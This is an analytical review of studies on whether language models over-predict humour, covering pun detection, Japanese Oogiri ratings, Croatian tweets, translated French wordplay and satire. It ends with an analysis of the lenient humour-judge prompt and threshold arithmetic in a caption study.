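We can't tell from the caption counts whether GPT-4.1 and the other closed models would have separated good captions from bad ones at a stricter threshold. One possible explanation for their leniency is that they detect an attempt at humour and answer yes whether or not it succeeds. If so, a stricter threshold would have done little to separate good captions from bad. Every caption in Zhang and colleagues' set was an attempt at a joke, so a perfect detector of attempts would have accepted them all, and the closed models accepted nearly all of them.

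Researchers often define humour detection as determining whether the writer intended a text to be humorous. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) uses this definition and treats the degree of humour as a variant of the task.

To test whether a model recognises only the form of a joke, a dataset needs texts that nobody meant as jokes as well as failed jokes. A model that detects attempts at humour will label the failed jokes funny but not the ordinary texts, whereas a model that labels everything funny will accept both.

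### An early test on ChatGPT

Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) ran a small version of this test in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* They asked an early ChatGPT roughly a thousand times for a joke, and 25 jokes made up about 90 per cent of the replies. They then edited those 25 by hand, asked ChatGPT "What kind of sentence is that" about each edited version, and noted whether it called the version a joke.

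Researchers removed the wordplay from 19 jokes but kept the question-and-answer format and the absurd subject. ChatGPT still classified eight of them as jokes, including "Why did the banana go to the doctor? Because it was sick." When the researchers also replaced the absurd subjects with ordinary ones, ChatGPT classified none of them as jokes.

They also tried the opposite edit, keeping each pun but rewriting the joke as a plain statement. ChatGPT classified only nine of the 25 statements as jokes and mentioned possible humour in four more. It missed "The math book was sad because it had too many problems", although the pun is intact. So the format seems to have mattered about as much as the pun.

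Jentzsch and Kersting concluded, fairly generously, that ChatGPT had some understanding of humour, because one joke-like feature on its own never produced the label "joke". The experiment was small and the model is long obsolete. The question was also open-ended, so the model could respond with a remark about grammar, and the results are little evidence of how often a model would answer yes if asked directly.

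### Familiar phrasing without a pun

In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) tested seven models on puns, on a much larger scale. A pun needs a word that has a second meaning or sounds like another word, and a context that supports both readings. In "I bought a boat because it was for sail", "boat" supports "sail" and "bought" supports "sale". Researchers can therefore check whether a sentence contains a pun without knowing whether anyone laughed.

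The researchers suspected that existing test data made the task too easy. In PunEval, a collection of puns and non-puns, 171 of the 173 test sentences that used one of six stock phrasings, such as "Old … never die, they just …", were puns. A model could do well on these sentences by recognising the phrasing alone. So the researchers built PunnyPattern, a set of 1,200 sentences with 100 puns and 100 non-puns for each phrasing. For example, one pun is "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke", and the matching non-pun ends "my life became chaotic".

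The figures in the table are percentages. The first three columns use the prompt that worked best for each model. For every model except Mistral, that prompt defined a pun, gave six examples and asked the model to name the words behind any pun it found. The last two columns use a zero-shot prompt. The false positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Model | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Precision, zero-shot | False positive rate, zero-shot |
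|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.7 | 88.1 | 25 | 65.8 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.7 | 91.6 | 47 | 57.6 | 72 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 71.5 | 94.2 | 40 | 68.1 | 46 |
| Mistral 3 (24B) | 72.1 | 87.5 | 39 | 72.1 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 74.1 | 87.5 | 31 | 61.1 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.5 | 98.3 | 45 | 62.5 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (70B) | 66.9 | 94.8 | 48 | 61.2 | 64 |

Half of the sentences are puns, so a judge that always answered "pun" would have a precision of 50 per cent. All seven models exceeded this, but they accepted many sentences that were only phrased like puns. DeepSeek-R1 found nearly every pun but also accepted 45 per cent of the non-puns, compared with about 23 per cent on PunEval. GPT-4o's false positive rate was 25 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent on PunEval. With the zero-shot prompt, five of the seven models accepted more than half of the non-puns.

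The models produced many false positives on sentences using "Old … never die", "I used to … but" and "Doctor, Doctor", but fewer on sentences beginning "When the". This is probably because many ordinary sentences begin with "When the", whereas people rarely write "Old bankers never die" except to make a joke.

Many of the non-puns look like attempts at humour. GPT-4o wrote them under human supervision, and its instructions included an example pair in which old squirrels "just go nuts" in the pun and "just go crazy" in the non-pun. A person might reasonably call the second version a weak joke. But the models were asked only whether the sentence contained a pun, so the familiar opening should not have counted.

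Training on human labels doesn't necessarily fix this. Zangari and Marcuzzo also trained RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, on 1,071 PunEval sentences. Its F1 score was 92.5 on PunEval's test sentences but 64.0 on a new set that paired each pun with a rewritten version that had no pun. Half of the new set were puns, so always answering "pun" would have scored 66.7.

*Dark & Stormy* (2025) reports the opposite error in detectors of the same type, trained on existing humour datasets. The researchers tested them on entries from the Bulwer-Lytton Fiction Contest, which rewards deliberately terrible opening sentences for novels. The detectors scored these long comic sentences about as funny as the openings of real novels. Detectors that had learned puns from short jokes also tended to miss puns that were only one part of a longer comic sentence.

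### Breaking the pun

Zangari and Marcuzzo made a second dataset, PunBreak, by spoiling each of 200 puns in four ways. One of the originals is "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which depends on "drag on". The table shows how each change affected this pun, and how often GPT-4o, with its best prompt, correctly said that sentences altered in the same way contained no pun.

| Change | New ending | GPT-4o's accuracy on such changes |
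|---|---|---|
| Synonym of the pun word | "wyvern" | 0.37 |
| Synonym of the hidden word | "prolong" | 0.59 |
| Nonsense that sounds similar | "brag gone" | 0.33 |
| Random word | "tick" | 0.58 |

GPT-4o did best overall. DeepSeek-R1 labelled 99.8 per cent of the intact puns as puns, but only about 10 per cent of the similar-sounding replacements as non-puns.

The dataset also contains 100 randomly generated sentences with no pun, as a control. The next table shows how often each model answered "pun" for each kind of sentence. The figures for broken puns are averages over the four changes.

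| Model | Intact puns, zero-shot | Broken puns, zero-shot | Random sentences, zero-shot | Broken puns, best prompt | Random sentences, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 83% | 12% | 54% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99% | 77% | 30% | 81% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 | 97% | 70% | 20% | 60% | 6% |
| Mistral 3 | 89% | 59% | 10% | 59% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 | 98% | 92% | 41% | 70% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 84% | 29% | 72% | 15% |
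| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 99% | 83% | 41% | 72% | 17% |

The zero-shot results for broken puns resemble the caption results. GPT-4o accepted 99 per cent of the intact puns and 83 per cent of the broken ones, while GPT-4.1 accepted 92.5 per cent of the funny captions and 84 per cent of the unfunny ones. With equal numbers of intact and broken puns, the seven models' zero-shot precision would be between 52 and 60 per cent, not far above the base rate of 50 per cent.

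In Cardiff University's *Why the long interface?* (2025), Mohammad Taher Pilehvar, a co-author of the paper, says that the models' success rate can fall to 20 per cent, much worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. That comparison can mislead, because accuracies this low come from groups that contain only broken puns, where a judge that always said "no pun" would score 100 per cent. Every model in the table accepted intact puns more often than broken ones, so none was worse than chance at telling them apart.

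### What the random sentences rule out

GPT-4o accepted 83 per cent of the broken puns but only 12 per cent of the random sentences, so it was not simply saying yes to everything. The model and the prompt were the same in both cases, so its signal detection criterion was presumably the same too. The difference must then come from the evidence, meaning that a broken pun looks much more like a real pun to GPT-4o than like an ordinary sentence.

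The control doesn't rule out that a general tendency to say yes is also a cause. With the zero-shot prompt, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1-Distill called 41 per cent of the random sentences puns, although these sentences don't have the form of a joke. Better prompts sharply reduced those errors, to 6 per cent for Qwen, but Qwen still accepted 70 per cent of the broken puns.

The control also doesn't show which feature of a broken pun misleads the models. "Long fairy tales have a tendency to tick", unlike an ordinary sentence, has both a joke's set-up and a word that makes no sense, and a reader could take the odd word as a sign of attempted wordplay. Oddness can't be the whole explanation, though, because some substitutions leave sensible sentences. In one pun about Tom's "stock answer" to a question on investment, the researchers replaced "stock" with "routine".

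Models may also recognise failed jokes by recalling the originals. Zangari and Marcuzzo examined the explanations that GPT-4o, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 gave for some of their mistakes. GPT-4o called "German sausage jokes are just the sausage" a pun and paired "the sausage" with "the wurst", the missing word that the joke needs. For a joke about whether a computer-literate dog's bark would be worse than its "octet", DeepSeek-R1 supplied "bite". The researchers suspect that the models internally repair such puns, and acknowledge that the training data probably included many of the originals. A model that recalls the original is still detecting an attempt at a joke, but it does so by recognising a particular joke it has seen before. It could not do this with entirely new failed jokes.

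Five native English speakers checked 80 mistaken explanations from each of the three models. The most common fault was claiming a meaning that nothing in the sentence supported, which they found in 66 of GPT-4o's explanations, 49 of Llama's and 50 of DeepSeek-R1's. The next most common was pairing words that neither looked nor sounded alike, with 50, 39 and 27 cases respectively. One explanation paired "wyvern" with "wizen", meaning to shrivel, although the sentence was about fairy tales and nothing in it suggested shrivelling. Mistakes about what a word means were much rarer, at 9, 17 and 8.

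Older models also invented jokes to explain. Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT why it was funny that a cookie went to the gym "to get a-cookie-dized", and it explained the phrase as a pun on "categorized". In *A good pun is its own reword*, Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found a model explanation in which "splice" could mean adding toppings to a pizza. They observed that once a model has picked the wrong word, it builds an explanation around it. Such explanations may follow the verdict without causing it, so they are only weak evidence of why a model labelled an item funny.

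In a pilot, several annotators thought that a few of the broken puns might still be puns, and agreement on the questions was only moderate (Fleiss's kappa was 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance). A few accidental puns would make the models look slightly worse than they are, but couldn't explain acceptance rates of 59 to 92 per cent.

### Puns that translation has spoiled

All seven of these models are now old. In *Puns Lost in Translation*, Ermakova, Kuzmin and Kamps (2026) tested two newer ones, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, on puns that had failed by accident. Automatic systems had translated the puns literally from English into French, which usually keeps the set-up of a joke but loses the double meaning. Trained translators found wordplay in 37 per cent of these translations, GPT-5.1 in 74 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in 86 per cent.

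The paper gives enough detail to calculate precision for another batch of automatic translations. The translators found wordplay in 44 per cent of them. GPT-5.1 accepted 89 per cent of the translations with wordplay and 45 per cent of those without, so its precision was 61 per cent. Gemini accepted 93 and 75 per cent, so its precision was 49 per cent, only five points above the base rate. Gemini, though newer, was therefore nearly as uninformative about French wordplay as the older models were about captions.

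Ermakova and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen the English pun and assumed that the translation preserved it. The wordplay prompt they print contains only the French text, which doesn't fit this explanation, though a model might sometimes recognise the English joke behind a literal translation. The test included no ordinary French sentences, so unlike PunBreak it can't separate sensitivity to the form of a joke from a general tendency to answer yes.

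### Good, bad and irrelevant answers in a Japanese joke game

Puns make it easy to check whether a joke has its necessary parts, but a judge of humour has to say whether people will enjoy the joke. In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of how funny answers were in Oogiri, a Japanese game in which players give a funny answer to a topic. For the topic "A taxi driver who has awakened", one answer is "I can make this traffic jam 'disappear.' Should I?"

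The researchers chose 200 topics from two Oogiri websites, half text and half images, and compiled eight answers to each. Three were human answers from the website: the one with the most votes, one with an average number, and the one with the fewest. A fourth was the top-voted answer to a different topic. GPT-4.1 wrote a deliberately serious answer, and GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a funny one. Four native Japanese speakers and the same three models rated each answer from 0 ("not funny at all") to 4 ("extremely funny"). The table gives the average scores.

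| Answer | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Top answer to a different topic | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| Serious answer | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4.1's joke | 1.62 | 2.90 | 3.20 | 2.85 |
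| Gemini's joke | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 2.89 |
| Claude's joke | 1.50 | 2.79 | 3.16 | 2.83 |

People rated the most popular human answers 1.33 points higher than the least popular, but the models' ratings of the two groups differed by only 0.13 to 0.25 points. The gap between the least popular jokes and the serious answers was much larger in the models' ratings, at 1.06 to 1.91 points, than in people's ratings, at 0.26.

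If the scores are normally distributed, these gaps give a rough estimate of how often each judge would rate an answer from one group above an answer from another. The models would rate a random most-voted answer above a random least-voted one 55 to 59 per cent of the time, and a least-voted joke above a serious answer 78 to 88 per cent of the time. For people, the figures are about 93 per cent for the first comparison and 61 per cent for the second, though averaging four ratings gives them an advantage over a single model score.

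The answers to the wrong topic are the clearest failed jokes in the study. If the taxi driver's line appeared under a picture of a dentist, it would still sound like a punchline but have nothing to do with the picture. People found such answers less funny than the serious ones, but all three models rated them funnier, and Gemini rated them about as highly as the human answers with the most votes.

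The serious answers serve the same purpose as the random sentences in PunBreak. Their low scores show that the models did not give everything a high funniness score. The contrast is less clear for Claude, which gave the irrelevant answers 1.99 and the serious ones 1.83 on text topics alone.

The models may have erred partly because they didn't recognise that the answers were irrelevant. When asked to score relevance, also out of 4, people gave the misplaced answers 0.94, while the models gave them between 2.46 and 3.20. Perhaps the models found a far-fetched connection between the answer and the topic, much as DeepSeek-R1 found "bite" in "octet". If so, they classed as successful a joke that didn't work for people, which is a slightly different mistake from recognising that a joke fails and approving it anyway.

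Overall, the rank correlation between the models' funniness scores and people's was 0.17 for Gemini, 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.27 for Claude, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was between −0.04 and 0.06 among the most-voted human answers, and between 0.43 and 0.48 among the serious answers. Both groups had four raters per answer and a similar spread in human scores, so the difference between them probably isn't explained by noisy averages or by the narrower range of quality within a group, though both can lower correlations.

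### Novelty and empathy

Sakabe and colleagues also asked for scores on novelty, clarity, intelligence and empathy. Empathy here means how easily a reader can imagine the situation and the feelings in an answer. Funniness rose and fell most closely with empathy in people's ratings, and with novelty in all three models' ratings.

Jerry Suls proposed in 1972 that the audience of a joke first notices something that doesn't fit, then finds a rule that makes it fit. An irrelevant answer doesn't fit, and there is no rule that makes it fit. People rated the misplaced answers 2.38 for novelty, slightly higher than the human answers with average votes, but only 0.73 for empathy. A judge that equated funniness with novelty would call them funny. It would make the same mistake with broken puns, since "wyvern" is unexpected at the end of a sentence about fairy tales.

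The correlations don't prove that novelty causes the high scores. Serious answers were by far the least novel, so any judge that mainly separated jokes from serious remarks would give funniness scores that correlated strongly with novelty, even if it ignored novelty itself. The models also gave all six scores in one reply, which could make the scores resemble each other. The apparent preference for novelty may therefore reflect how the models separate jokes from serious remarks, rather than explain why they score jokes highly.

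### From broken puns to unfunny captions

A pun can be complete and still not be funny, like the Einstein line in Sun and colleagues' instructions. A judge could therefore sort every sentence in PunBreak correctly and still call every punning caption funny. Zangari and Marcuzzo also note that some of their nonsensical replacements may be amusing because they are absurd, even though they aren't puns.

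This limits what we can conclude about the captions from the pun results. Those results show models missing a basic kind of failure, where there is no wordplay at all. The same models are probably not much better at noticing when wordplay is present but isn't funny, though PunBreak doesn't measure that.

The Oogiri study is closer to the caption experiment because it measures funniness and GPT-4.1 was a judge in both. GPT-4.1's scores hardly changed between popular and unpopular jokes but dropped sharply for serious answers, as the explanation predicts. If it judged the captions the same way, a stricter threshold would not have helped much. It would remove serious texts first, and the caption set had none, so the judge would soon reject good and bad jokes at similar rates. The comparison is indirect because the Oogiri answers were in Japanese and the models gave scores instead of a yes or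 no.

The models seem to recognise more than the form of a joke. All three gave the most popular Oogiri answers slightly higher scores than the least popular, and at least two of the caption judges probably recognised some of the worst captions as unfunny. Recognising the form also doesn't explain why a model would judge an attempt at a joke to be funny. Sakabe and colleagues suspect that training on people's preferences makes models less likely to give negative verdicts, and that models also favour text written by other models.

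## Is over-prediction general, and is it peculiar to closed models?

To find out whether over-prediction extends beyond one batch of captions and some puns, we need other tests that publish a judge's positive rate or enough figures to calculate it. The positive rate equals the base rate times recall, divided by precision, so those three figures are enough, but accuracy alone is not. Few papers provide what is needed. *From Punchlines to Predictions* (2025), a paper on stand-up comedy, lists some early zero-shot tests of ChatGPT but reports finding no research focused on statistical measures of zero-shot accuracy in humour detection.

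### Croatian tweets

In 2025, two researchers in Croatia had two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, label 6,000 Croatian tweets. Two native speakers had already judged whether each tweet's writer meant it to be funny to a general audience. An expert settled their disagreements, and 17 per cent of the tweets were labelled humorous in the end.

| Judge | Positive rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
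|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58% | 91% | 51% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 88% | 48% | 27% |

Each model called more than three times as many tweets humorous as were humorous under the final labels. The expert was strict, which accounts for some of the gap, but the first annotators in each pair called 24 per cent of the tweets humorous and the second annotators 34 per cent. The models could also answer "maybe humorous", which the researchers counted as a yes if the model's stated confidence was at least 50 out of 100. Even if every "maybe" were counted as a no, GPT-4 would have called at least 44 per cent of the tweets humorous and Gemini at least 45 per cent.

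The prompt included four labelled tweets, two humorous and two not, so this wasn't strictly a zero-shot test. The models over-predicted despite these examples.

Their verdicts were still much more informative than those of the caption judges. A yes from either model raised the odds that a tweet was humorous by a factor of about 1.8, compared with at most 1.1 for the closed models on captions. Many of the tweets were ordinary remarks, such as a complaint about having too much work, and the models rejected about half of the tweets that people had labelled not humorous. So a judge can over-predict heavily without its precision falling to the base rate.

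Some of the false positives may be the annotators' mistakes. Both models labelled as humorous a tweet that recommended forgiving your enemies because nothing annoys them more. All three annotators labelled it not humorous, although it is a version of a joke often credited to Oscar Wilde.

The researchers drew a more favourable conclusion from the same data. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The average was 0.28 between a model and an annotator and 0.27 between two annotators, so they suggested that a model could serve as a second annotator. But kappa doesn't show the direction of disagreement. These models disagreed with people mostly by calling more tweets funny, whereas two people can disagree about individual tweets and still call a similar number funny.

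The two models agreed with each other far better, with a kappa of 0.63, so combining their votes would not have helped much. Judging from that kappa and their positive rates, a rule that accepted only tweets both models called humorous would still have accepted roughly 47 per cent.

### Laughter in Japanese chat

Inoue, Elmers and colleagues (2025) got a very different result with GPT-4o, another closed model, in *Why Do We Laugh?* They used 900 text conversations between pairs of Japanese speakers. Five annotators judged whether the next person would laugh at each of 25,289 points, and a majority said yes at 14.8 per cent of them. GPT-4o answered the same question zero-shot when instructed to reason about the conversation step by step. Its precision was 42 per cent and its recall 45 per cent.

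These figures imply a positive rate of about 16 per cent and a false positive rate of about 11 per cent. GPT-4o missed more than half of the laughable moments, but it predicted laughter almost exactly as often as the majority did.

GPT-4o was also stricter than the average annotator. Of the five annotators' individual votes, 32 per cent were "laughable", twice GPT-4o's rate. Under the rule Zhang and colleagues used for captions, which requires only two votes out of five, the base rate would have been 47 per cent, and GPT-4o would have seemed to under-predict severely.

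Yet in Zangari and Marcuzzo's zero-shot test, GPT-4o called more than half of the non-puns puns. The two tests may have used different versions of the model, but the contrast suggests that a model's leniency can vary with the items and the question.

The chat result is still compatible with the idea that models recognise the form of a joke. Most remarks in a friendly chat don't have that form, so a model that relies on it has few opportunities for false positives. Inoue and colleagues also sorted the laughable moments by the reason for laughing. GPT-4o recognised 70 per cent of those that defied expectations and 63 per cent of those with self-deprecating humour, but only 30 per cent of the nostalgic moments and 15 per cent of the merely cheerful ones. In one moment it missed, a person says they haven't heard about Milo, a powdered drink, for a long time. The categories are only a rough guide,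 since GPT-4o wrote the explanations behind them and assigned the moments to them.

### Tests that can't show which way a judge leans

Ryan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Humor in Pixels*, asked six models whether each of 2,800 comics, from series such as *Garfield* and *XKCD*, was humorous. Annotators had labelled only 33 of the comics as not humorous, so a judge that always answered yes would have been right 98.8 per cent of the time. The six models were right between 98.7 and 98.9 per cent of the time. If the published precision, recall and F1 are averages weighted by class size, the scores for the open-weight model LLaVA-OneVision-7B are exactly those of a judge that always answered yes.

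With a base rate this high, no judge's positive rate can be far above it. A second task, in which the models had to name each comic's style of humour or answer that none applied, gives a better hint. Of the 33 comics without humour, the closed models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro identified one and three respectively, and the four open-weight models identified six, three, one and none. The rates are very low in both groups, but 33 comics are too few to compare the models. Some of these comics may also contain jokes that the annotators didn't get, because the annotators were asked whether they understood the humour.

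In *When Jokes Cross the Line*, Johns, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 1,211 YouTube Shorts, of which 49.6 per cent were labelled humorous. They report only accuracy. When about half of the items are funny, the difference between the true and false positive rates is roughly one less than twice the accuracy.

| Model | Access | Accuracy | True minus false positive rate, in points |
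|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | closed | 57.6% | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | open-weight | 56.4% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | closed | 54.2% | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | 53.4% | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 50.1% | 0 |

Claude's accuracy was no better than chance, which doesn't show whether it called too many items funny or too few. The models were also at a disadvantage because they read only transcripts, while the annotators watched the videos. A model could reasonably judge a transcript unfunny if the humour was all in the delivery.

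The zero-shot results in *One Joke to Rule them All?* (Turgeman, Shani and Shahaf, 2025) are ambiguous for the same reason. Two open-weight models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, labelled texts from four balanced collections: questions about Amazon products, dad jokes, headlines and one-liners. Their accuracy was between 40 and 56 per cent. The researchers chose these models partly for their poor performance, and used base versions, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. We can therefore learn little from these results about the models people normally use as judges.

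In *Cards Against LLMs* (2026), five models picked the funniest card from a set, and their choices agreed only modestly with people's. Because the models had to choose one card, this test can't show whether they tend to say yes when asked if something is funny.

### Open-weight and closed models on the same items

Keeping a model's weights private can't in itself make it label more items funny, so any effect would have to come from things that tend to go with closed access, such as the model's size or how the developer trained it. If closed models do over-predict more, they should label more items funny than open-weight models given the same items and prompt.

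Ermakova and colleagues provide a fairly direct test. They gave their French wordplay prompt to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how often each model's verdict matched the human label on two sets of translations. All the professional translations contained wordplay, as did 37 per cent of the literal automatic ones.

| Judge | Access | Match, professional | Match, automatic | Positive rate, automatic |
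|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | closed | 87% | 54% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | closed | 96% | 50% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B | open-weight | 97% | 41% | about 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | open-weight | 88% | 43% | about 85% |
| Always "wordplay" | | 100% | 37% | 100% |

The positive rates for Qwen and Llama are estimates that assume each model recognised wordplay equally often in both sets, which is nearly true of GPT-5.1 and Gemini. If Qwen and Llama recognised it ten percentage points less often in the automatic translations, their positive rates would still be about 86 and 78 per cent. So both open-weight models over-predicted, probably at least as much as GPT-5.1. They were also probably much smaller than the closed models, so we can't separate the effect of a model being open or closed from the effect of its size.

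A third set of translations shows how a high base rate can hide this problem. The set came from a better translation system, and 79 per cent of the translations contained wordplay. All four models matched the human labels on 77 or 78 per cent of them, slightly less than the 79 per cent they would have matched by always answering yes.

Whether a model was closed or open-weight made no clear difference for English puns either. In Zangari and Marcuzzo's zero-shot test, the two closed models accepted 55 and 72 per cent of the non-puns, and the five open-weight models accepted between 39 and 65 per cent.

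In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the words in sentences from Romanian news outlets with English, French, German or Italian ones, then asked models to label the sentences as satirical or factual. The table gives the share of factual sentences that each model called satirical when given no examples or training.

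| Model | Access | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | open-weight | 92.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | closed | 64.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | closed | 48.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | open-weight | 40.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | closed | 27.8% |

An open-weight model has the highest rate and a closed model has the lowest, with the others mixed in between. Newer models in the table don't always have lower rates. Gemma 4's rate is less than half that of its predecessor, but GPT-6 Luna, the newest OpenAI model in the table, has a much higher rate than GPT-5 mini.

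Whether a text is satire depends on what its writer intended, so these figures don't show how often the models would call a bad joke funny. Smădu and colleagues also counted a reply as an error if their software couldn't read it, so some of Gemma 3's apparent false positives may be badly formatted answers.

Language models also over-predict in content moderation, but there the closed models did better. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) tested five closed models, including the Claude 3.5 Haiku that judged the captions, and six open-weight models on harmless online comments. The closed models wrongly called fewer of the comments toxic. Size may explain much of the difference, because the open-weight models were mostly small and larger models made fewer such errors within each group. Every model made more errors on harmless comments that contained offensive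 words. This resembles accepting a sentence as funny because it is phrased like a joke, though a model may not be equally ready to criticise a comment as toxic and to praise a caption as funny.

### What the caption experiment compared

The caption experiment included only one untrained open-weight judge, Qwen3-VL-4B before Zhang and colleagues trained it. Its precision was 0.523, compared with 0.460 to 0.474 for the closed models. Training on the labelled captions raised its precision to 0.636, and replacing the yes/no answer with a probability and a cut-off of 0.66 raised it further to 0.670.

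Zhang and colleagues based their conclusion about closed models on a comparison with the final version of Qwen, which differed from the closed models in training as well as access. The trained Qwen model's precision was about 0.20 higher than the closed models', but 0.147 of that difference, or 70 to 75 per cent, is between two versions of the same open-weight model, so access can't explain that part.

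The remaining gap of five or six percentage points between untrained Qwen and the closed models could be due to chance, given the margins of error on 266 captions. It could also reflect any other difference between the models, such as their size or how well they understand pictures.

The paper gives untrained Qwen's precision without the four counts, so we can't tell whether it over-predicted. Only 120 of the 266 captions were funny, so a precision of 0.523 means it accepted at most 229, or 86 per cent, slightly below GPT-4.1's 88 per cent. But the true figure could be much lower. A model that accepted 222 captions, 116 of them funny, would have this precision and be nearly as lenient as GPT-4.1. The precision would be the same if it accepted only 44, 23 of them funny, which would make it stricter than the trained Qwen model.

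Other experiments also show how much training can change an open-weight model. LLaMA-2 and Mistral scored between 40 and 56 per cent zero-shot, and between 87 and 97 per cent after Turgeman and colleagues trained them on the same kind of humour as the test. Models trained on one kind and tested on another scored only 51 to 75 per cent, so a lot of what they had learned was specific to the collection. In the satire experiment, the trained open-weight models called between 18 and 38 per cent of factual sentences satirical, compared with 41 per cent for untrained Gemma 4 and 92 per cent for untrained Gemma 3.

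### What a fair comparison would need

To test whether closed models are more likely than open-weight models to call a caption funny, researchers would have to give both kinds the same captions and prompt, without training any of them on the labels. They would also have to publish each model's counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. The models should be of similar size, but developers of closed models rarely disclose it, so researchers could reasonably match models by their scores on general tests instead.

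One or two models per group would not be enough to compare open and closed models. In the satire test, the two Gemma models differed by 51 percentage points and the three closed models by up to 37, so the answer could depend on which models the researchers chose.

Zhang and colleagues could have done part of this with what they already had. They presumably have untrained Qwen's verdicts and could publish the missing counts from them. They also used Qwen3-VL-235B, an open-weight model nearly sixty times as large, to write captions in a separate check, and could have had it judge the 266 captions too.

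That many captions would probably be enough to detect a ten-point difference in positive rate, such as 88 versus 78 per cent. Detecting a difference in precision would take far more. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real five-point gap like the one between untrained Qwen and GPT-4.1, researchers would need about 1,600 accepted captions per judge if each judged a separate set. They might need somewhat fewer if both judged the same captions.

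## How much of the yes comes from the way the question is put?

Closed and open-weight models both call too many items funny when asked the same question, so the question may be part of the cause. The judge prompt in the appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper makes "humorous" a very easy answer to reach.

They wrote this prompt for their own discriminator, the Qwen model. They say only that they used a "unified 0/1 binary classification" with structured outputs for the closed models. The printed prompt fits that description, since it requires a 0 or a 1 in a fixed format, and the researchers probably gave it to every model, though they don't confirm this.

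### Six ways to be funny

The prompt is based on the General Theory of Verbal Humor, which the linguists Salvatore Attardo and Victor Raskin published in 1991. The theory describes a joke in terms of six "knowledge resources". The table applies them to "Working from bone", the invented caption for a dog asleep across a laptop.

| Resource | What the judge has to look for | "Working from bone" |
|---|---|---|
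| Script opposition | a contrast, surprise or double meaning | yes, office work and a dog's life |
| Logical mechanism | clever logic, wordplay or a twist | yes, the pun on "home" |
| Situation | tension, taboo or a harmless breach of norms | perhaps, a dog sleeping on the job |
| Target | someone's error, misfortune or foolishness | perhaps, people who work from home |
| Narrative strategy | a delivery that adds to the effect | perhaps, the deadpan statement |
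| Language | puns, rhymes or ambiguity | yes, the same pun |

Zhang and colleagues tell the model to answer "humorous" if any one of the listed theories of humour explains a humorous effect in the item. "General wit or cleverness" also counts, even if it fits none of the theories. The prompt gives no reasons for answering 0 (not humorous), and its only example output is a 1.

"Working from bone" would pass easily, even if only one colleague in five smiled at it. Attardo and Raskin developed their theory to describe and compare jokes, and a bad joke can also have a contrast, a target and a pun. Some of GPT-5's writing instructions also required it to build the caption around the picture's most striking incongruity, which is the first thing the judge has to look for.

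A strict reader could still reject a weak caption under this prompt, because the rule requires that a resource create a humorous effect, and a failed pun arguably doesn't. The prompt is therefore lenient only if the model treats the presence of a resource as proof that it works. The results on broken puns and Oogiri answers suggest that models often do this. Nobody can check whether the caption judges did, because the prompt tells them to analyse each resource but output only the verdict.

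### The arithmetic of "any one is enough"

Suppose a judge checks each of the six resources separately. For an unfunny caption, it has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a given resource creates humour, independently of the other five. The chance that it makes no such mistake is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent, so if one resource is enough for a yes, it accepts about 88 per cent of unfunny captions.

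Suppose also that the judge finds each resource in a funny caption 50 per cent of the time. The table shows how this judge would do under different rules if 45 per cent of the captions were funny, as in the caption data.

| Resources needed for a yes | Unfunny captions accepted | Funny captions accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| any one | 88% | 98% | 0.48 |
| at least two | 58% | 89% | 0.56 |
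| at least three | 26% | 66% | 0.68 |
| at least four (a majority) | 7% | 34% | 0.80 |
| all six | 0.1% | 2% | 0.95 |

The judge detects the same things in every row, and only the rule for combining them changes. Requiring all six would be useless in practice, because the judge would reject 98 per cent of the good jokes. Requiring three or four would be much more informative than requiring "any one". The first row resembles the closed models' results, but this is no evidence that they judged in this way, since the 30 and 50 per cent figures are invented.

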